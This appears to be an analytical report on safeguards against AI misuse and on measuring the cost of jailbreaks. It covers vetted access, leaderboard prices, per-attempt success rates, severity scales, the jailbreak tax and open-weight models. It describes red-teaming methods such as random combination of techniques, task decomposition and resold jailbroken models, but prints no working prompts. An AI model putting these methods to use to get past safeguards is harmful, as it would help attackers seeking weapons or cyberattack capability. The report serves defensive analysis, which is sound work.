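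Members also give up some privacy. According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. They generally have to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. This is awkward for security firms, whose requests may describe unrepaired flaws in their clients' systems. Anthropic has made an exception for some organisations that it already allowed to use its strongest models without data retention. It also planned a system that would let eligible companies store the records in cloud space they control.

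A vetted account is also worth stealing. According to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), Defense Access members have until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, which are codes that let software use an account. Anyone who copies a key can use the account too.

Professional credentials also don't establish what someone intends to do. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development. A check of their qualifications might have confirmed that they were scientists without revealing the purpose of their work. Vetting has to cover the project and the employer as well as the person, which is partly why it takes weeks.

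### Permission for one purpose

A service can also limit what an approved user may do. The payroll system could let each manager see the total for one department, once per budget round. The manager could then prepare the budget but couldn't collect overlapping totals. Two managers could still pool what they learned, but each would have fewer useful answers to share.

Anthropic has used several limits of this kind. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it announced a biology access programme that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for members but keep the cyber ones. Members of the Red Team tier may test only systems they are authorised to test, and the service still blocks actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware. But a request rarely proves who owns a system, so the authorisation rule depends partly on the customer's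 honesty and on later monitoring.

Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws, sets a tighter limit by restricting the form of the model's help. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to businesses through this product in August, according to *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026). Customers choose the code to scan but can't have an open-ended conversation with the model. Someone could still submit another company's code and use the reported flaws to attack it, but they would have less opportunity to ask for help with other parts of the attack.

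Narrow permissions suit routine work best. A researcher who follows a surprising result into another field may have to apply again and wait, and each application gives the company more information about unpublished work. People whose jobs don't fit any category may get no access. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a product listing, notes that an organisation doing general software work cannot get access to that model, although ordinary software also needs protection from attacks.

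### Sharing information between companies

Even if a company could link every request to the person who sent it, it would miss an attacker who takes some answers from Claude and others from ChatGPT. Each company's log would contain only some parts of the task, and its monitor would have nothing to flag if those parts were harmless by themselves.

AI developers have begun to share some information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an information-sharing agreement from March 2025, a progress update on threats and vulnerabilities from February 2026, and a paper on incident reporting from May 2026. When a company shares a newly discovered jailbreak, others can test and repair their own models. The company can do this without revealing anything about its ordinary users.

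Detecting split tasks requires companies to share more intrusive information than a general warning about a method, which doesn't show that accounts at two companies belong to the same person. To establish that, the companies would have to compare payment details, network addresses or the requests themselves. Comparing only accounts that one of them already considered suspicious would expose fewer people but miss an attacker whose requests had all looked harmless. Comparing all accounts would create a joint record of what a large share of the public asks AI.

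Mistakes would also spread from one company to another. If one company wrongly banned a novelist, they might lose access to every major model at once, with no obvious place to appeal. Having a person review each warning before a company acted on it would reduce this risk, but the delay might let the attacker finish. No agreement between companies can cover an open-weight model that someone runs on a private computer, because no company sees those requests.

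### Controls outside the model

Some defences don't depend on knowing who asked what, because they apply when someone tries to use the answers. If the newspaper worries that readers are getting prize answers from its crossword bot, it can ask the finalists to solve a new puzzle in a supervised room. How many accounts a cheat used, or which chatbot supplied the answers, then matters much less. However, honest finalists have to travel to the room, and the newspaper has to wait longer to announce a winner.

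In computer security, the equivalent is to repair flaws before anyone exploits them and to protect systems so that one flaw isn't enough to compromise them. Some developers already include the state of defences in their definition of a dangerous model. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists a Meta threshold for models that can find and exploit critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can find and repair them. Under that definition, the same model becomes less dangerous if defenders find and repair flaws faster.

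Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts think AI helps find flaws quickly, but that repairing them remains the bottleneck. An organisation has to test a repair and sometimes shut down a system to install it, which a hospital or power company can't do at just any hour. Vetted users of a strong model can therefore find many flaws without making anyone safer until the repairs are in place.

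In biology, controls can apply when someone buys materials. Many companies that make DNA to order check the requested sequences and the customer, so a person with a complete set of answers may still be unable to get the materials they need. These checks can delay legitimate research and require laboratories to disclose what they are working on. Each supplier also sees only its own orders so, like AI companies, suppliers have trouble linking related requests. However, they have the advantage of shipping a physical product to an address.

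## How the cost of a jailbreak is measured

None of these defences stops every attacker, so companies often try to make misuse take more time, effort or money instead. OpenAI, for example, wants universal jailbreaks of its Astra model to take considerable time and effort to find. Checking whether a company has achieved this requires measuring the effort. Testers have used expert hours, dollars and success rates, which capture different parts of the difficulty an attacker faces.

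### Four kinds of cost

The newspaper's crossword bot can illustrate four costs that an attacker may face:

| Cost | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a method | The time and failed attempts before something works | A reader spends a weekend getting one prize answer |
| Using it again | The effort needed for each further answer | The method works on the next clue in a minute, or needs a day of changes |
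| Skill | The knowledge an attacker must already have, learn or hire | Only someone who understands chatbots well could have found the method |
| Risk of being caught | Lost accounts, investigation and punishment | The newspaper notices and bars the reader from the competition |

These costs can change separately. When someone publishes a method, other people no longer have to find it, but they may still need skill to use it. A universal jailbreak often takes a lot of work to find and little to reuse, while someone who splits tasks may need a new plan for each task. If a company starts banning suspicious accounts sooner, experimenting becomes riskier even though the filter is no better at blocking requests.

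The attacker's risk of being caught is the hardest thing to measure. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI points out that an attacker who tries one model after another may attract the attention of security staff. But FAR.AI's price estimate, like the other measures in use, does not quantify that risk.

### Expert hours

A simple measure is how long a team of experts needs to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives figures from the UK's AI Security Institute, where Davies's team had spent two years attacking models from most of the leading companies. The team broke one model in about 10 minutes and another, released six months later, in just over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. Even so, it had eventually broken every system it had tested.

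The times also depended on the subject and the company. On one model, a jailbreak for a narrow set of biological misuse requests took about five hours, while one for other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. For the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

Davies attributes the progress mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, not to models becoming more capable. In data from a public contest, scores on a graduate-level science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

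Davies calls hours a "pretty rough metric", and the comparison between the two models shows why. The team already knew the public attack that took 10 minutes, so that figure leaves out the time spent inventing it. Part of the increase to seven hours may simply mean that this attack had stopped working. On the other hand, the team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, so an hour of its work probably achieved more in late 2025 than a year earlier. If so, the figures understate how much the safeguards improved.

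Bounty programmes report many more hours of testing, but an hour of a specialist team's work can evidently achieve as much as many hours of a crowd's. Over 1,000 hours of bounty testing on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak, while the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

### A price in dollars

FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by automated search. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks. They tried each candidate on eight harmful requests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

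Candidate jailbreaks that worked on at least half the requests in a field moved on to 24 new requests. Those that again worked on at least half moved on to the full set of 72. A candidate counted as universal in a field if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%).

The published price of a jailbreak is the total cost of the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The search found 63 for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the published prices of $58 and $278 imply total costs of about $3,700 and $5,000. Gemini's price is nearly five times Grok's mainly because fewer combinations worked on it, about one in 56 compared with one in 16 on Grok.

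These prices are for a jailbreak that is universal in at least one field. According to the technical report, the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for either model, and the jailbreaks it did find tended to work in only one field. This contradicts FAR.AI's announcement, which states that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every field.

But the biology result may make the models look safer than they are. FAR.AI used automated judges to decide whether each attack had worked, and the judges missed a third of the biology attacks that human reviewers considered successful. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to pass. Passing was still possible, since some biology jailbreaks did pass on an earlier version of Grok.

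An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for someone who stops at the first success. Roughly,

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried

If an attempt cost 5 cents, each candidate took 20 attempts on average and one candidate in 40 worked, the expected cost of finding one that works would be $40.

The team increased this estimate when the working jailbreaks were near-duplicates, reasoning that ten variations of one trick amount to only one weakness. That adjustment is debatable because a random search is just as likely to hit one of ten variations as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks, although a company could probably patch the variations more easily.

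The two methods rank the same models as weakest, but not the same fields. By the simple average, cyber was Grok's cheapest field, at $24. By the second method, it cost $206, more than any other field in which the search found a universal jailbreak for Grok.

The result also depends on how efficient the imagined attacker is. The standard estimate assumes the attacker uses a quick check to discard poor candidates. Without that check, Grok's median price across the five fields rises from $164 to $925, and Gemini's from $393 to about $3,300. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried, so the ranking is much more reliable than the dollar figures.

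### Why two models have only a lower bound

The team found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not calculate an average cost for either model. Such jailbreaks may still exist, because the team tested only 1,000 of the more than 100 million combinations that the techniques can form.

If one combination in 333 worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain no working ones about 5% of the time:

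(1 − 1/333)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Timm and colleagues can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 333 combinations work. From this limit, they calculate that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 on average.

The true price could be only slightly above the $14,200 lower bound, or there may be no universal jailbreak to find. The bound also depends on how much testing FAR.AI did, so another 1,000 failed candidates would have raised it without any change in the models. It is the same for Claude and GPT in every field, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it is not evidence that either Claude or GPT is better defended than the other.

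### What the price leaves out

The most important omission from FAR.AI's test is decomposition, which means splitting a harmful task into separate requests. Each attack in the test put a whole harmful request into one message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups. A split task consists of requests that the service should answer, so a company could make universal jailbreaks a hundred times more expensive without raising the cost of splitting a task.

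A high price on the leaderboard is not evidence that a model resists decomposition. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in its test, yet the model completed more than 40% of the split tasks in DecompBench. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the DecompBench tasks did not involve weapons.

An estimate of the cost of decomposition would have to include planning the parts, checking the answers and combining them. These steps can be an obstacle. In Sun and colleagues' programming experiment, nearly half of the plans failed after the planning stage.

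FAR.AI's price also leaves out the cost of acquiring skill. One experienced tester put together 500 further combinations by hand, of which 385 were universal for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The success rate for Grok was 77%, compared with 6.3% for the random search, so someone with this experience would need far fewer attempts. Even this tester's combinations included no universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT.

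The estimate assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, which took skilled work to build. FAR.AI therefore warns in its announcement that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price. The test also excludes methods that adapt to a model's refusals, and Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that it is deliberately not the hardest possible test. A capable attacker might therefore pay less than the leaderboard estimate, while a beginner without the software might pay much more.

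The price also doesn't measure how useful the answers are to the attacker. The automated judges checked whether answers were relevant and detailed, but not whether they were correct, so an attacker could spend $58 on a jailbreak and get wrong answers.

A service may also be expensive to jailbreak because it refuses too many harmless requests, and one that refused every request would be impossible to jailbreak. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a safety index that accounts for this by also scoring how often models answer harmless requests. The index gives a score instead of a cost, so it can't replace FAR.AI's estimate, but the two would be more informative together.

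Rankings can also change with the type of test. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, tested commercial models with both single messages and longer conversations, and the models ranked differently on the two tests. FAR.AI's scripted follow-ups cover only a small part of what can happen in a real conversation.

Any such price also applies only to the time of testing, because companies can change a service after its release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracked models' responses to a fixed set of biology questions from early October to early November. Most results were steady, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 during a single week in July, and the model's safeguards have changed since then.

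### One attempt and many attempts

Another way to measure resistance is to count how often attacks succeed. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a model's safeguards will fail in one attempt. Its tests use attacks collected in public contests, including some that take several messages. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4% of attempts to get help with chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. The figures for Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%.

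An attacker can raise the chance of success above these low rates by trying more than once. If attempts were independent and each had a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to three of Gray Swan's rates and to the lowest rate in a contest it held that month.

| Model and test | One attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 250 attempts |
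|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, contest | 0.3% | 3% | 14% | 53% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 97% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% | 77% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 47% | 96% | over 99.9% |

A model that resists more than 97% of single attempts could still fail to stop most persistent attackers. Reducing the success rate per attempt is worthwhile, though. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker would need about 333 attempts on average, compared with 16 at 6.2%, and each failure would give the company another chance to notice the attack.

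But real attempts are not independent. A rate of 2.9% could mean that every attack works occasionally, or that a few attacks work every time and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a failed attack would achieve nothing, so the table would overstate the danger. The table would understate the danger from an attacker who learned from each failure. It also doesn't account for the company banning the attacker halfway through.

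The November contest suggests that success depends heavily on the attacker. In twelve days, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, of which 157,308 (2.8%) broke the models' safeguards. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, had any success. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of working, someone who sent 100 messages would have about a 94% chance of at least one success. Many participants may have given up after a few messages, but those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each, probably because they had found methods they could reuse.

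A reusable method matters most when a project needs several forbidden answers. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, getting ten answers would take about 345 attempts on average. With a universal jailbreak that worked 75% of the time, it would take about 13. A company might well notice hundreds of blocked requests from one account, so a universal jailbreak can reduce both the work and the risk of being caught.

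Rates from different contests are hard to compare. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts in an earlier contest, or 3.4%. The fall to 2.8% does not show that safeguards improved, because the earlier contest used different models and tested 44 kinds of harmful behaviour by AI agents.

### How severe a jailbreak is

Cost measures what an attacker has to put in. To decide how urgently to respond, a company also needs to know what the attacker gets out. Anthropic addressed this in July 2026 with a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which scores each one on four axes:

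| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | It adds nothing | It gives expert-level results that could do severe harm |
| Breadth | How many targets and tasks it works on | It works on one software flaw | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How easily someone who knows the method can turn it into a working attack | It takes much effort and skill with AI models | The model does most of the work |
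| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the method | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

Adding the four scores gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is level 0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

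Discoverability and ease of weaponisation cover much of a jailbreak's cost, meaning the work and skill needed to find and use it, so an easier jailbreak scores higher. Capability gain and breadth describe the benefit to the attacker. A jailbreak that takes almost no effort but only repeats what existing tools can do is therefore level 0, while one that took months to find could be severe if it gave experts a new ability.

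A jailbreak's severity can fall without any change in the model, because capability gain depends on what else is available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero, even though finding the jailbreak could cost the same in both cases.

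The result also depends on who judges the capability gain. Anthropic thought the Amazon researchers' technique gave attackers nothing new, which would put it at level 0, while the US government considered it a national security threat. A shared scale would show that they disagreed about capability gain, but they would need evidence to settle the question.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own system, modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) that security teams use for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. Agreement across the industry would help governments compare reports from different companies, which now use several scales. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, for example,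 gives a higher score to a jailbreak that works on models from many companies.

Software security uses one system, CVSS, to rate how serious a flaw is and another, EPSS, to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks to both for lessons about rating jailbreaks. Separate scores for severity and likelihood would suit AI too, because a single score can make a common but minor jailbreak look the same as a rare but dangerous one.

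Split tasks are hard to rate on any scale that scores one jailbreak at a time. Anthropic's draft lets reviewers raise the level when a jailbreak links with other known ones to create a much greater risk. But in a pure decomposition attack, each answer may add little to what an attacker could already do, so a reviewer who scored the answers separately could rate every one at zero. To measure the attack's severity, the reviewer would have to score the combined result.

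## Whether higher costs will keep working as models improve

A company that makes jailbreaks expensive hopes to deter people from misusing its model. An attacker has no reason to use a guarded model if its help costs more than it is worth, or more than the same help would cost elsewhere. Suppose *C* is the expected cost of getting the model's help, including the risk of punishment. The help raises the attacker's chance of success by *p*, success is worth *V*, and an equally good alternative costs *A*. The attacker will use the guarded model only if

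*C* < *pV* and *C* < *A*

A reader who thinks the crossword bot's answers would add a one-in-ten chance of winning a £1,000 prize should be willing to spend up to £100 for them. If a friend will solve the puzzle for £40, the newspaper can stop the reader from jailbreaking the bot by raising the cost of a jailbreak above £40, but the reader will then pay the friend and still cheat. To prevent the cheating, the answers would have to cost more than £100 from both the bot and the friend.

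Better AI can lower *C* by doing the attacker's work, raise *pV* by giving more useful help, and lower *A* by making good models easier to get. Defenders can also raise *C*.

### How much effort is enough

Would-be attackers differ in how long they will persist, so the same delay deters some and not others. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses this variation to estimate risk. Testers measure how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards. Experts estimate how long a harmful project takes with and without the model, and how much time would-be attackers are willing to spend. The model's added risk is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it.

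Suppose 100 readers are tempted to cheat at the prize crossword. Sixty would spend up to 3 hours on it, thirty up to 15 and ten up to 100. Solving the puzzle with reference books takes 20 hours.

| Situation | Quickest way to cheat | Readers who cheat | Added by the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bot | 20 hours with reference books | 10 | – |
| Bot without safeguards | 1 hour with the bot | 100 | 90 |
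| Safeguards that take 30 hours to get past | 20 hours with reference books | 10 | 0 |
| Safeguards that take 10 hours to get past | 11 hours with the bot | 40 | 30 |

Safeguards that take 30 hours to get past remove all of the added risk, even though a determined reader could defeat them. Making them take 300 hours would not reduce the risk further, because the ten most persistent readers already prefer the books at 30 hours.

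The weak point of this method is its estimate of how long a person who wants to cause mass harm will keep trying. Nobody has good data on this, so Clymer and colleagues rely on surveys of experts. They also limit their example to novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

### When AI does the attacker's work

Much of the cost of a jailbreak is skilled labour, which AI could make cheaper. Suppose that getting past a company's safeguards costs $100,000, of which $90,000 pays for labour and $10,000 for other things, such as accounts. If AI halves the price of the labour every six months, the total falls quickly:

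| Time | Labour | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $90,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 6 months | $45,000 | $10,000 | $55,000 |
| 1 year | $22,500 | $10,000 | $32,500 |
| 18 months | $11,250 | $10,000 | $21,250 |
| 2 years | $5,625 | $10,000 | $15,625 |

A person with $30,000 could not afford the jailbreak at first but could after about 13 months, even though the safeguards had not weakened.

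These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the price of labour halved only once a year, the total after two years would be $32,500. If labour made up half the original cost instead of 90%, the total would be about $53,000.

The company could keep the labour cost at $90,000 after two years by making the jailbreak take sixteen times as much work. That may be achievable, since the UK's AI Security Institute saw a roughly fortyfold rise between two models released six months apart.

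Some attacks already need little human labour. Timm and colleagues priced an automated search in which the cost of each attempt depends on what the developer charges for the text the model processes. If developers cut their prices, this kind of search gets cheaper.

An attacker also needs an AI system that will do the work, such as an open-weight model without refusals or a commercial model that someone has already jailbroken. If this system is much less capable than the guarded model, it may replace only the routine part of the labour, so the price may fall more slowly than in the table.

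AI agents are making the labour behind cyberattacks cheaper. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that use them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. But they exploited familiar weaknesses and gave the typical attacker no new capability. These attacks were break-ins, not jailbreaks, but finding a jailbreak also takes a lot of trial and error.

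AI may also remove an ethical barrier to misuse. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* argues that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because the long training that gives people dangerous skills also teaches them ethics. An AI adviser could supply the skills without the training. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, since doctors and engineers also have careers to lose, which could explain why so few do harm.

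### More valuable answers

A fixed cost deters fewer people as a model's help becomes more valuable. A $15,000 cost might put off a criminal who expects that help to bring in $10,000, but not one who expects $200,000.

The value of AI help with hacking has probably risen a good deal. In December 2026, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations to reconsider their risks. Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking exercise the AI Security Institute had built, one with no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A model that can complete a whole operation is worth more to an attacker than one that explains a single step, because the attacker needs to supply or hire less skill.

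Better defences reduce that value, because an attacker gains little from a model that is very good at exploiting a flaw if most organisations have already fixed it.

For some attackers, *V* can't be usefully measured in money. A person determined to kill many people may be willing to spend everything they have. They won't decide that the attack costs too much, but a high cost can still stop them if they run out of money, time or skill.

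### Whether jailbreaks make answers worse

If a jailbreak makes a model's answers less accurate, it also makes them less valuable. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss on questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions about biology and mathematics, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and compared the accuracy with that of the original model. The jailbreak tax is

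(original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

They counted only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals did not affect the result.

The largest loss of accuracy was 91%, on school mathematics problems. The original model, Llama 3.1 70B, solved about 94% of them, but the jailbroken model solved only about 8%. Other jailbreaks caused almost no loss, and how often a jailbreak got an answer did not predict how good the answer would be. The tax was about as high for a model with 405 billion parameters as for one with 8 billion. On that evidence, a company might have hoped the tax would keep protecting stronger models.

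A team at Anthropic came to a different conclusion a year later. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the jailbroken models on five sets of science questions, mostly about biology. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length.

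The studies may differ partly because they used different jailbreaks. In Nikolić and colleagues' study, the largest losses came from methods in which another AI rewrote the request or its context, and a stronger model may not be able to undo the confusion this causes. Most of Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks put the request into code, which stronger models are better at reading. The studies also tested different models. Nikolić and colleagues mainly compared sizes of Llama 3.1, while Zhu and colleagues compared later models with a wider range of reasoning ability.

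An attacker can choose the best jailbreak that still works, so the most important figure is how much that one reduces the model's accuracy. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, one automated attack got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifier and reduced the models' accuracy on the harmless questions by less than 5%. Versions that were better at evading the classifier did not reduce accuracy further. Most of the other jailbreaks no longer worked against the classifier, and some of those that still worked reduced accuracy by about a third.

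Jailbreaks may still considerably reduce a model's performance on harder work. The average loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning, compared with 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks caused a 40% loss in a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals.

Small losses can also compound over a long project. Suppose a project needs ten correct answers in a row and the losses are independent. With a 33.1% loss on each answer, the attacker would succeed only about 2% as often as someone using the model without a jailbreak (0.669¹⁰). With a 7.7% loss, the figure would be about 45%. An attacker who can check each answer and ask again would do better, but checking is easier for computer code than for laboratory advice.

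Zhu and colleagues advise companies not to rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe. This advice seems right, even though they studied one company's models and used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. A company that wants to count on the tax would have to measure it for each model, task and jailbreak, and again whenever any of these changed.

Decomposition attacks can also lose effectiveness when the guarded model refuses some parts or the attacker combines the rest badly. These losses may shrink too. Jones and colleagues found that attacks tended to succeed more often as either the guarded model or the attacker's own model improved.

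### Open models and resold access

No company controls the cost of the alternatives to its model. If an open-weight model can do a task for $2,000, raising the cost of jailbreaking a commercial model from $15,000 to $100,000 will not stop people from doing that task. The same increase could matter a great deal for tasks that no open-weight model can do.

Open-weight models often refuse dangerous requests too, but Davies reports that they are about 15 times easier to break than closed systems. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every harmful request the team made directly, but three simple attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested, including biological and chemical weapons.

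The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of a person's time. The quickest used a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model without any changes. Struppek and colleagues found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. DeepSeek could improve the safeguards on its own service but can't repair copies people have already downloaded.

The refusals still stopped people who asked once and gave up, but they gave almost no protection against someone with 15 minutes and access to social media.

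Open-weight models have also become more useful to attackers. The AI Security Institute has warned that they could soon have cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. In its November report, the NCSC said attackers' costs had fallen largely because of widely available hacking software, which the attackers combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

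Resellers sell access to commercial models through accounts that are not the buyer's own. The model's refusals and classifiers may still apply, but the buyer avoids identity checks and has less to lose from a ban. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets also sell jailbroken models and AI-powered hacking services.

These markets spread the cost of a jailbreak over many people. A seller who spent $14,000 finding a universal jailbreak, roughly FAR.AI's lower bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could recover it from 100 customers at $140 each. Users can therefore pay much less for a jailbreak than the cost that deters people from finding one.

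### When other tools catch up

Getting past one model's safeguards also becomes less useful as other tools improve. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that would have given a large uplift in 2021 gives none today, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

The Log4Shell flaw may still pose considerable danger even when a jailbroken model provides zero uplift, meaning that the model adds nothing to that danger. A scanner that helps a company find the flaw in its own systems can also help an attacker find it in someone else's. The danger falls only where people have repaired the flaw.

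Once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a safeguard mainly burdens honest users. A company that ties its rules to what other models can find, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, has to keep checking those models. If it relaxes a safeguard too early, it gives attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere, and if it waits too long, it denies defenders help that attackers already have.

### How defenders can raise the cost again

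Developers have made attacks on their best-protected models much harder. Most of the jailbreaks in Zhu and colleagues' set, many of them from experienced testers, no longer defeat Anthropic's classifiers. The classifiers have also become cheaper to run, so a company can apply them to more traffic. Davies found that resistance to attack depends mainly on investment in safeguards. If that remains true, a company can raise *C* even as models improve, but it has to keep paying for the work.

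A well-defended model can still fail against a different kind of attack. FAR.AI searched for a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol and found none, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention one that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

Faster repairs give an attacker less time to profit from a method. If the company in the resale example blocked the jailbreak after ten sales instead of 100, the seller would have to charge each buyer $1,400 to recover the same $14,000. Selling the method widely also makes the company more likely to hear about it.

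The imaginary developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper updates its safeguards every 24 hours using newly discovered jailbreaks. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys them on the black market when the price falls to what a novice might pay. These purchases would remove the cheapest jailbreaks from sale, but a company known to buy them might encourage people to produce more.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) calculates the cheapest way to deter an attacker who responds to what a defender does. In this model, deterrence works if the rate at which the defender discovers weaknesses, multiplied by the rate at which it repairs them, reaches a certain threshold. A company that takes twice as long to repair weaknesses must therefore discover them twice as fast. If the unit costs of discovery and repair are κ and η and the threshold is θ, the lowest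 total spending on both is

2√(κηθ)

provided that the defender has to increase both rates. Because of the square root, a threshold four times as high requires only twice the spending. This is mildly encouraging for defenders, but the result says nothing about how quickly better AI will raise the threshold. The cheapest deterrent may also not be the best policy, because a company might do better to accept some losses than to pay for full deterrence.

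Fixing a reported jailbreak depends on someone at the developer receiving the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. But when Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, including evidence of detailed help with a chemical weapon, he received only an automated reply. At the time of their article, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific way to report jailbreaks.

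Bans can make an attacker start again. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the delay from bans separately from the effect of other safeguards. Testers keep their accounts so they can continue working, but each time the company would have banned them, it adds the time needed to replace an account to their results. A different team measures that time. If a cheat needed 300 attempts to break the crossword bot, lost an account after every 20 and took two hours to replace each one, the bans would add about 30 hours.

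If each new account requires a different real person, AI can't do all of this work for the attacker. An attacker who can get identities cheaply will still lose less. Automated attacks may also be easier to notice. The NCSC found that the AI agents it studied made a lot of noise in the systems they attacked, but warned that later tools might be stealthier. A company may notice an automated search for jailbreaks because most attempts fail.

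### What defenders can do with a delay

Safeguards that fail after a year can still be useful if people use that year to prepare. In computer security, for example, defenders can use a powerful model to find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable one. Those repairs still protect the systems after the safeguards fail or an open-weight model catches up.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) studies who has to wait when a developer restricts access to a model. Sophisticated attackers may steal the model, buy access through others or use a foreign equivalent, while a small organisation that wants to defend itself may have none of these options. In Commey's main example, such attackers take 1.05 years on average to get an adequate substitute, and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, about 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute.

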